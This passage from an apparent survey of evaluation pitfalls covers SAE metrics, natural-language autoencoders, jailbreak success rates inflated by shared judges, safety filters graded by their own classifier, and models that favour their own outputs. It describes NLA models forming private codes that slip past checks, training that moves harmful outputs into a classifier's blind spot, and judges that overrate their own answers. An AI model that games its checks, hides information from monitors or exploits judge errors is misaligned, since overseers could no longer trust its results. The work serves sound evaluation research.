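The two measures put the eight SAEs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so explained variance would have been a good way to choose between them. But BatchTopK's explained variance of 0.89 does not show that it found most of the features. In the earlier experiment, explained variance was not reliable even for ranking, since recovery ranged from 7% to 43% at the same explained variance of 0.71.

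### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues turned to null baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and kept some parts at random values:

- in the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary entries are random directions, and only the encoder, which sets the weights, can learn;
- in the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's directions are random, and only its thresholds and the dictionary can learn;
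- in the *soft-frozen decoder*, the dictionary entries can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on explained variance and three other metrics. An automated labelling score measures how well a language model can describe what activates each entry. *Sparse probing* trains a simple classifier on one or a few entries, for instance to detect the language of a text. *Causal editing* swaps the SAE's weights for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as what language Parisians speak. The table gives results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs.

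| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.79 against the SAEs' 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that metric. No single baseline did this well on all four metrics. For example, the frozen decoder has the best probing score of the three baselines but the worst editing score.

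"Match" also overstates the statistical results. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't establish that the versions are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the most striking results, can still learn a lot, even though each entry must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying that close to any entry's starting direction is below one in 10³¹⁵, but an entry can partly align with a feature much further away. If w is the starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the entry 0.8w + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a similarity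 of 0.6 with f. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, an entry could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with such a feature. The editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a baseline for probing. Chanin shuffled the dictionary entries of a trained SAE, so that every weight multiplied the wrong direction, and reran the standard tests. The sparse-probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the labelling score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the weights, which come from the encoder. The frozen decoder's encoder is fully trained, so its good probing score doesn't show that random parts can pass the test. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline and scored 0.638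 against 0.721, where chance is 0.5.

Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights throughout, adjusted to have the usual number of active entries. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on every test, with 0.291 against 0.697 on causal editing and 0.744 against 0.858 on sparse probing with five entries. The editing test therefore distinguishes a trained SAE from an entirely random one, at least in this layer of Gemma. Its scores seem to span a much narrower range elsewhere. On Llama-3-8B, one of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

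A defender of SAEs might say that features are spread over groups of entries, so tests of single entries are unfair. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate entries one at a time, which makes sense only if single entries mean something. They also point to probing with five entries, where the best baseline came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE. This only partly answers the objection, since a feature might be spread over fifty entries. Even so, a good editing or labelling score still needs to be compared with a baseline, because a dictionary tied to random directions can score about as well. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, and present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

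### Why reconstruction error looks so precise

Chanin's audit examined six metrics from *SAEBench*, the standard benchmark for SAEs. It tested whether scores stay the same across reruns with new random seeds, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with true quality on synthetic data.

Two metrics failed badly. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether ablating the entries most associated with gender removes the bias. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test ablated 500 entries instead of the usual ten, its correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) ablates the entries associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks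 whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for others. At its usual setting, its correlation with true quality was about zero. At larger settings, TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when the classifier could use 16 entries. The most reliable alternative to reconstruction was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even it had trouble distinguishing variants of a single design. Some papers already use a test suite of that size. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, reports results on 113 probing tasks and causal editing over five training runs.

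Chanin measured each metric's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread between different SAEs divided by the fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, at most 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated labelling. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each, reconstruction error also ranked the four in the same order every time.

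This precision is expected of a training objective, because every training step pushes the reconstruction loss down, so it falls smoothly. Computing it also requires no labelled datasets, extra classifier or random choice of entries to label, the parts of the other metrics that Chanin wants to improve. None of these advantages depends on whether the dictionary contains the right features. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would pass the tests for noise and discrimination. TPP with 500 ablated entries nearly proves this, since it gave the same winner for all three seeds even though its scores fell during training.

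The four Matryoshka SAEs also show how a precise metric could mislead. They differed in how many shortened versions of the dictionary had to reconstruct the activations at each training step. Reconstruction error was always lowest for the SAE with the fewest, probably because the shortened versions compete with the full dictionary during training. With five entries, sae-probes always ranked a different SAE first. Nobody knows which ranking was right, because these SAEs were trained on a real model. The audit compared sparse probing, SCR and TPP with true quality, but not reconstruction error, which Chanin recommends reporting by default.

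### SAEs against simpler tools

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by testing whether it beats a simpler tool on a task. Chanin summarises three such studies from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE entries did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, tested *steering*, which means pushing a model towards some behaviour by changing its activations. Steering with SAE entries worked less well than asking for the behaviour in the prompt or steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept. A Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task, and announced in the title of its report that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

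These comparisons don't depend on the SAE's own objective, and an SAE could have won them. It should have done especially well when labels were scarce. If the dictionary had a feature for the concept, a few examples would be enough to find it, while logistic regression would have to learn a direction from scratch. The poor result is therefore evidence against the idea that SAEs isolate the concepts people care about.

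The comparison with simpler tools such as logistic regression is weaker evidence about whether the dictionary's entries are features of the model. A model might not have a single feature for a concept that people choose to test, so a correct dictionary might not help with that concept. Logistic regression also has access to everything in the activation, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The simpler tools work only for concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled, whereas an SAE can suggest ones that nobody was looking for.

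Work on SAEs has continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a new variant. This is compatible with the negative results, since an SAE can help researchers form hypotheses even if many of its dictionary entries are wrong.

### Activations translated into text

A newer method describes activations in sentences instead of dictionary entries, but its training and scoring still rely on reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A *verbaliser* turns an activation h into text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The team measures progress by the fraction of variance explained, using the same formula as for SAEs, and reached 0.6 to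 0.8. Anthropic, where the team works, has used these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit models before release.

Both the method and its metric assume that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text also describes what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation, and they test their explanations in other ways. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) is less cautious and describes the fraction of variance explained as "a quantitative measure of explanation fidelity".

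Some text-based methods avoid this problem. *Activation oracles* learn to answer questions about an activation from examples where researchers already know the answer from the original text. These known answers provide an independent check, but limit training to facts that researchers can label.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment close to a null baseline. An NLA's training begins with sample explanations written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The experimenters replaced these with implausible statements and then trained as usual. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an NLA's statements are plausible. Even in NLAs that started from plausible explanations, the share of plausible statements fell from 21%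 to 7.6% during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show mathematically why the score can also ignore true statements. NLAs scale activations to length 1. The lowest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve with a text z is then

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have produced z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the loss stays at 2, exactly as if there were no text. Training gives the verbaliser no reward for this information, because it doesn't change the average.

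Reconstruction scoring can also fail to penalize false statements. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a published NLA that scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, one at a time, and the reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because reconstruction is an insensitive test of single claims. In a related control, reconstruction picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changed the score, while blanking out its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general topic and not on the details.

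Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were fully known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. Testing with a separately trained reconstructor revealed the codes, because the share of statements in the coded positions that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

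Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their much larger NLAs and found little sign of them. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. These tests would catch a code that depended on wording or order, but they might not catch the kind Dingeto found, because a false statement stays false when it is paraphrased, moved or translated.

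Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and gave the explanations to a separate language model, which had to answer questions about the original text without seeing it. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but they also contained more unsupported claims and more badly written passages. For a sentence about a performer's real name, one explanation gave several invented names, some of which resembled the right one. In explanations from four NLAs Anthropic had released, more than 75% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, although the other model could use the explanations to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

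Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the two teams disagree about whether the problem gets worse. Neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful. Both could check only claims about the model's input text. The claims that matter most in an audit are about the model's internal state, such as whether it represented the situation as a likely test, and researchers can't check these against that text.

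Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to that use. In one, an NLA describes the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it reads a document. The same model then guesses facts about the document, such as when it was written or the author's age or native language. It usually guessed better from the NLA's descriptions than from the document itself, which suggests that the descriptions bring out knowledge the model has but doesn't report when asked.

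Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the scores for identifying a text's historical period and for revealing how the model solved mathematics problems declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. For example, repeating the original text word for word could satisfy the objective without explaining anything. Someone who used reconstruction alone to decide when to stop would have trained too long to get the best results on those two tests.

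Checks against other interpretability tools can share the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features, but both come from training on reconstruction, so they could make some of the same mistakes. One of their case studies has better support, from the training data itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

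## Red-team success judged by the attacker's own classifier

An automated search for jailbreaks may collect dozens or hundreds of responses for each forbidden request, most of them refusals or nonsense, so researchers use a classifier to sort them. The classifier guides the search by picking out promising attempts, which the attacker keeps or builds on. Researchers may then use the same classifier to compute the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues write J₀ for the classifier that guides the search and J for the judge that counts successes.

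If J₀ and J are the same classifier, the method and the metric both rely on its judgments. Under the earlier definition, condition C is that the classifier accepts a response, and the shared assumption A is that any response it accepts is harmful. The method searches for responses that satisfy C, and the success rate measures how often it finds one.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and trained a classifier to detect offensive replies. According to the classifier, 3.7% of the replies to the first 500,000 questions were offensive. They then trained the question-writer further, rewarding it when the classifier judged a reply offensive, and the rate rose to over 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the same word. Questions on that theme may have drawn more offensive replies from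 the chatbot, or they may have drawn replies that the classifier tended to misread. We can't tell which from the 40% figure, because it comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward.

Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier with many false positives only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, reports that several earlier studies nevertheless evaluated their attacks on the same metric the attacks optimised, and warns that this can lead to "substantial gaming".

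### How a judge's errors enter the success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really are harmful by whatever standard the researchers have set. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. If the attacker submits one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

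expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term counts real successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second counts failures that it labels as successes. The measured success rate is guaranteed to equal α only if the judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

Their example has two equally safe systems, each with an α of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%. The expected ASR is therefore 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, but the gap comes entirely from the judge's different error rates on the two systems.

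*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran one attack on two models and applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labelled every response and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, too small a difference to show which model was more vulnerable. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier reversed the order, with 4.4% and 1.9%, although that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

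In the paper, the moderation classifier wrongly accepted 11 of the 498 Llama-2 responses that the annotator had rejected, a false positive rate of 2.2%, and 34 of 494 for Llama-3, or 6.9%. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier read only the response, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous out of context.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated evaluators against 600 human labels and found a false positive rate of 2.3% and a true positive rate of 76.4%. At these rates, the expected measured success rate would be 2.3% for an attack that never works and 39% for one that works half the time. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 9%, so the evaluators overstate success rates below that and understate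 those above it.

Researchers who know both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

An ASR of 39% then converts back to roughly 50%. But the error rates must be measured on the same kind of responses that the judge is scoring. The leaderboard's FPR was 7.6% for requests about chemical threats and below 3% in every other area, so even the topic affects the error rate, and a search can change it much more.

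### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Suppose an attack never works. Every response it gets is harmless, and the searching classifier wrongly accepts 2% of harmless responses. The attacker collects 50 responses per goal and submits one that the classifier accepted, or the last one if it accepted none. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

The classifier therefore finds a "success" for 64% of the goals. If the same classifier also scores the attack, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 64%. The rate would be about 32% with a judge that repeats half of the classifier's mistakes, and about 2% with a judge whose mistakes are unrelated, because a mistake by the classifier doesn't make a mistake by that judge more likely.

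| Responses collected per goal | ASR from the same classifier | ASR from a judge that repeats half its mistakes | ASR from an independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 32% | 2% |
| 392 | over 99.9% | 50% | 2% |

All three judges have the same FPR of 2% on a random sample of harmless responses, so a standard accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them. They differ on the submitted responses because the search selected for one classifier's mistakes. The independent judge's FPR stays at 2% only if it scores just the submitted response. If it scored all 50 and counted the attack as a success when it flagged any of them, it would be selecting for its own mistakes, and its FPR would also be 64%.

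The example assumes that the classifier's errors on the 50 responses are independent. Real responses to one request often resemble each other, so a classifier may misjudge nearly all of them or none, which would lower the 64% towards 2%. A search that learns from the classifier's verdicts could instead raise the 64%, because it would move towards the kind of response that the classifier gets wrong.

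A classifier can realistically repeat half of another classifier's mistakes. *HarmBench* provides a test classifier for the final score and a separate validation classifier for attackers' searches, and forbids optimising on the test classifier. On about 600 responses with human labels, the validation classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier made 41. They shared 26 errors, but would have shared only three or four if their errors were independent. The overlap probably comes from their training. They start from different base models, but the validation classifier was trained on half of the test classifier's training examples, which GPT-4 had labelled.

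*HarmBench* concludes that the two classifiers are distinct enough for the test score to remain valid. That seems optimistic for long searches, since a test classifier that repeats half of the validation classifier's mistakes lets through half of the false successes. But the 26 shared errors include real successes that both classifiers missed, so the overlap in false positives alone could be larger or smaller. Searching with the validation classifier is still much better than using the same classifier for both searching and scoring.

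### Many tries and shared mistakes

A high success rate after a long search can also be real. If each response has probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of K responses is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the same formula as in the worked example but with real successes instead of false ones. With a p of only 1%, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

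In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat succeeded for 89% of goals, against 31% for an established attack. For the new attack, they collected 392 responses per goal, and a scoring classifier chose the one it rated most harmful. A judge then decided whether that response was a success. For the established attack, the judge saw only one response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues, who re-examined the study, compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

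Huang and colleagues nominally separated the two roles by using different classifiers as the scorer and the judge, but they trained both in the same way, on different data from the same source. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scorer choosing the response, and again with the judge both choosing and judging it. The success rate was only modestly lower with the separate scorer.

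The difference may be small because most of the chosen responses really were harmful, so any competent judge would have accepted them. Or it may be small because two classifiers with the same kind of training make the same mistakes, in which case the swap removed hardly any of them. Human labels on the chosen responses, or a judge built on different principles, would show which explanation is right. The comparison wasn't designed to do that. Chouldechova and colleagues mention the small difference to justify a simplification, and for this part of their argument they assume the judge is perfect.

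They show that increasing the number of tries can by itself account for a large gain in the success rate. The rate for a single response stayed at around 0.2 under almost all of the model settings they tested, while the rate for the best of 49 responses climbed much higher under some of them. They also tested the model without any attack, sending it 160 unaltered requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and collecting 50 varied responses to each. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, and the judge accepted at least one response for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

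Repeated sampling is a null baseline here, since an elaborate attack should at least beat asking the same question 50 times. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% also doesn't show that the model is unsafe, because the judge had 50 chances per request to make a mistake, and many of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a helpful answer would clearly have broken the stated policy.

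Many tries and a shared classifier therefore raise the success rate for different reasons. An attacker who can ask 392 times may really obtain a dangerous answer, so a rate based on 392 tries can fairly describe the risk. It is misleading only when compared with a rate based on one try, and giving both attacks the same number of tries fixes that. A shared classifier adds false successes, which give an attacker nothing. Equal tries wouldn't remove these, but a judge whose errors are unrelated to the classifier's would remove most of them.

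When both effects are present, a success that took more tries is more likely to be a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for mathematics problems, where an imperfect checker decides which of a model's solutions are correct. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. If it accepts one solution in five, about 8% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it accepts one in 25, about half are wrong, and if it accepts one in 50, they could all be wrong. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that appears once in hundreds of responses needs more careful checking than one that appears in a third of them.

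Evidence on how much this matters for real attacks is mixed. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected success rates for the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted responses that really are harmful. Some rates fell considerably, but repeated attempts still found more real successes than single attempts. False positives often affected long searches less, because most of those searches had found several harmful responses and so didn't depend on one doubtful verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, reports that popular attacks owe much of their apparent success to the judge's false positives, especially one attack that can take up to 10,000 samples per request. Both findings can be right, since a search that often succeeds depends less on the judge's mistakes than one that rarely succeeds.

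Using the same model to attack and to judge doesn't always inflate the measured success rate. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku did both. To check for bias, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the attempts again. Haiku had counted 92 as at least partly successful, and GPT-5.4 counted 100. Haiku was stricter on 11 of the 14 attempts where the two disagreed. The comparison gives no sign that Haiku overcounted its own successes, though it would miss any false positives the two models share.

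### Judges against human labels

How much a search can exploit a judge depends on the judge's false positives, and researchers need human labels to measure those. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels for 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts. Five people rated each response, and the researchers rescaled the median rating from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The table shows how far some of the automated judges' scores were above or below the human score on average. It also shows how closely each judge's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal.

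| Judge | Average error (positive = overstates harm) | Correlation with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR judge | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.023 | 0.900 |

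The PAIR judge comes from the PAIR attack, which *HarmBench* lists among those that used the same classifier for both search and evaluation.

The search for refusal phrases did worst, and it shows that an attack and its metric can share an assumption without sharing a classifier. Many attacks are designed to stop a model from refusing, on the assumption that a model that doesn't refuse will give useful help. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success relies on the same assumption. Souly and colleagues found that it is often false. One published attack had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when they tried to reproduce the result, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

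They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for a model with no safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers, which helps explain the negative correlation in the table.

Souly and colleagues' own judge scores a response as

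score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but gives no convincing detail therefore scores close to zero.

*HarmBench* tested each judge on random harmless paragraphs in place of responses to harmful requests, which amounts to a null baseline. The search for refusal phrases classified only 28% of them correctly and counted the other 72% as successful attacks. HarmBench's own classifier was right on 98%, which leaves the 2% false positives of the worked example. A harder test used responses that were harmful but unrelated to the request. GPT-4 with the PAIR prompt classified all of the harmless paragraphs correctly but only 79% of these mismatched responses, compared with 93% for the HarmBench classifier.

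Later judges are more accurate, but still not accurate enough for long searches. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its FPR was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other, which is harder because it excludes refusals. If errors were independent, a search through 50 harmless responses per goal would find a false success for 95% of goals at the first rate and 86% at the second. On the harder set, the JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were labelled failures by humans.

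Mu also points out a shared assumption in the comparison. The JADES team built one of the two datasets, and the JailMeter team, which developed another judge, built the other. A team's idea of a successful jailbreak may influence both its judge and its labels. JADES ranked first on both datasets, which is better evidence than a win on its own data alone.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* studied the responses that a search is likely to select. The researchers ran five attacks on four models, kept the responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge accepted, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, the labelers rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than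 chance.

The judges might do better on ordinary responses, since one judge had already wrongly accepted every harmless response in this set. A second judge that made exactly the same mistakes would accept the whole set and be right half the time, so we would expect accuracy near 50% if the judges share most of their false positives. The 22% depends on how many samples each attack contributed, so it isn't a typical precision for published attacks. But this is the relevant test for somebody who searches with one of these judges and counts successes with another, and the judges' accuracy on it was close to chance.

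Human labels are also limited, because researchers disagree about what they should record. *HarmBench* counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the code it produces doesn't work, while Souly and colleagues require useful information. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had labelled as successes, so disagreement was greatest on the cases that determine the success rate.

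### Filters scored by their own classifier

Developers can make the same mistake when they test a defence. A safety filter gives each response r a harm score g(r) and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold t. To find out how much harm gets through, the developers need to look for harmful responses among those the filter passed. If they use the same classifier with the same threshold, they are looking for responses with

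g(r) < t and g(r) ≥ t,

and there are none. The filter reports no leaks, whatever it misses. A filter that gave each response a permanent random number as its score would report none either, so the result tells nobody anything about safety, just as a zero projection told nobody anything about gender bias.

A classifier's false positives make an attack look more successful than it is, while its false negatives, harmful responses that it labels harmless, make a filter look more effective. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured the false negatives of Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of a test set of injections, which are hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI agent. If Llama Guard 3 had also supplied the labels, both measured rates would have been zero.

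When the same classifier filters responses and judges attacks, the measured success rate may not fall exactly to zero in practice. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used one classifier for both tasks on a small chatbot. Without system prompts, the filter replaced every response that had a harm score of 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the reported success rate of 50 jailbreak prompts fell only from 98% to 90%.

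This is probably because the classifier reads the prompt and the response together. After the filter inserted a refusal, the evaluation scored the new exchange, and the classifier may have flagged it because it still contained the jailbreak prompt. If the evaluation also used a threshold of 0.5, nearly all of the remaining 90% must have been refusals, since the filter had already replaced everything else above the threshold. In that case, the shared classifier would have made the filter look far worse than it was. The guarantee of no leaks holds only if the filter and the evaluation score the same text with the same threshold. Abdulkadir names the shared blind spot as a limitation and recommends separate models or human evaluation.

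A separate model helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of those 30, but would have passed only about three if the two models' errors were independent. A developer who used Jev as a filter and checked it with Llama Guard 3 would therefore find at most half of these 30 responses.

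The problem grows when developers train a model to satisfy the classifier, because training can push the model's harmful responses into the region where the classifier is wrong. Lee and colleagues looked for this by rewarding two small language models for responses that Jev considered safe, while other judges, which had no influence on the reward, measured the harm that Jev passed. They kept track of two quantities:

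- the *amount* of passed harm, which is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that are harmful but confidently passed by Jev;
- the *share* of passed harm, which is the proportion of the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.

The number of harmful responses that Jev passes can fall while the share it passes rises. In an invented example, a model gives 100 harmful responses before training, and Jev passes 10 of them. After training, the model gives 20, and Jev passes 5. The number passed has halved, but the share has risen from 10% to 25%. The model is safer, but Jev is less reliable at detecting the harmful responses that remain.

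This was roughly what happened when the reward was Jev's probability. According to Qwen3Guard, the main outside judge, the amount of harm that Jev passed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share rose in most. When the reward was a yes or no from Jev, the amount rose in both runs, so the training had moved more harm into the blind spot. Jev's own verdicts couldn't have revealed this, because Jev had classified those responses as safe.

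Training against a classifier can still produce real improvements. Training Llama 3.1 8B with Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts, and a bonus for helpfulness on ordinary ones, reduced the attack success rate from 0.287 to at most 0.033, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training. But a human check of responses from late in training found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently classified as harmless. Lee and colleagues showed these ten to several language-model judges, including some of the most capable models available, and none identified more than one as harmful.

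## Language-model judges that share the method's errors

Language models are especially prone to correlated errors, like those Jev shared with the other judges, because they learn from similar text and developers often train one model on another's output.

### Models that judge their own answers

A judge and the model it evaluates are most closely related when they are the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two datasets. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without seeing who had written which. The researchers asked twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the judge's confidence because the order strongly affected the choice. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order was swapped.

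Researchers found *self-preference*, a tendency for models to rate their own output too highly. To take invented figures, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own with a confidence of 0.6, the two scores would add up to more than 1, so at least one model would be overrating itself. The real scores added up to more than 1 for each pair of models. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell accordingly, which suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as theirs.

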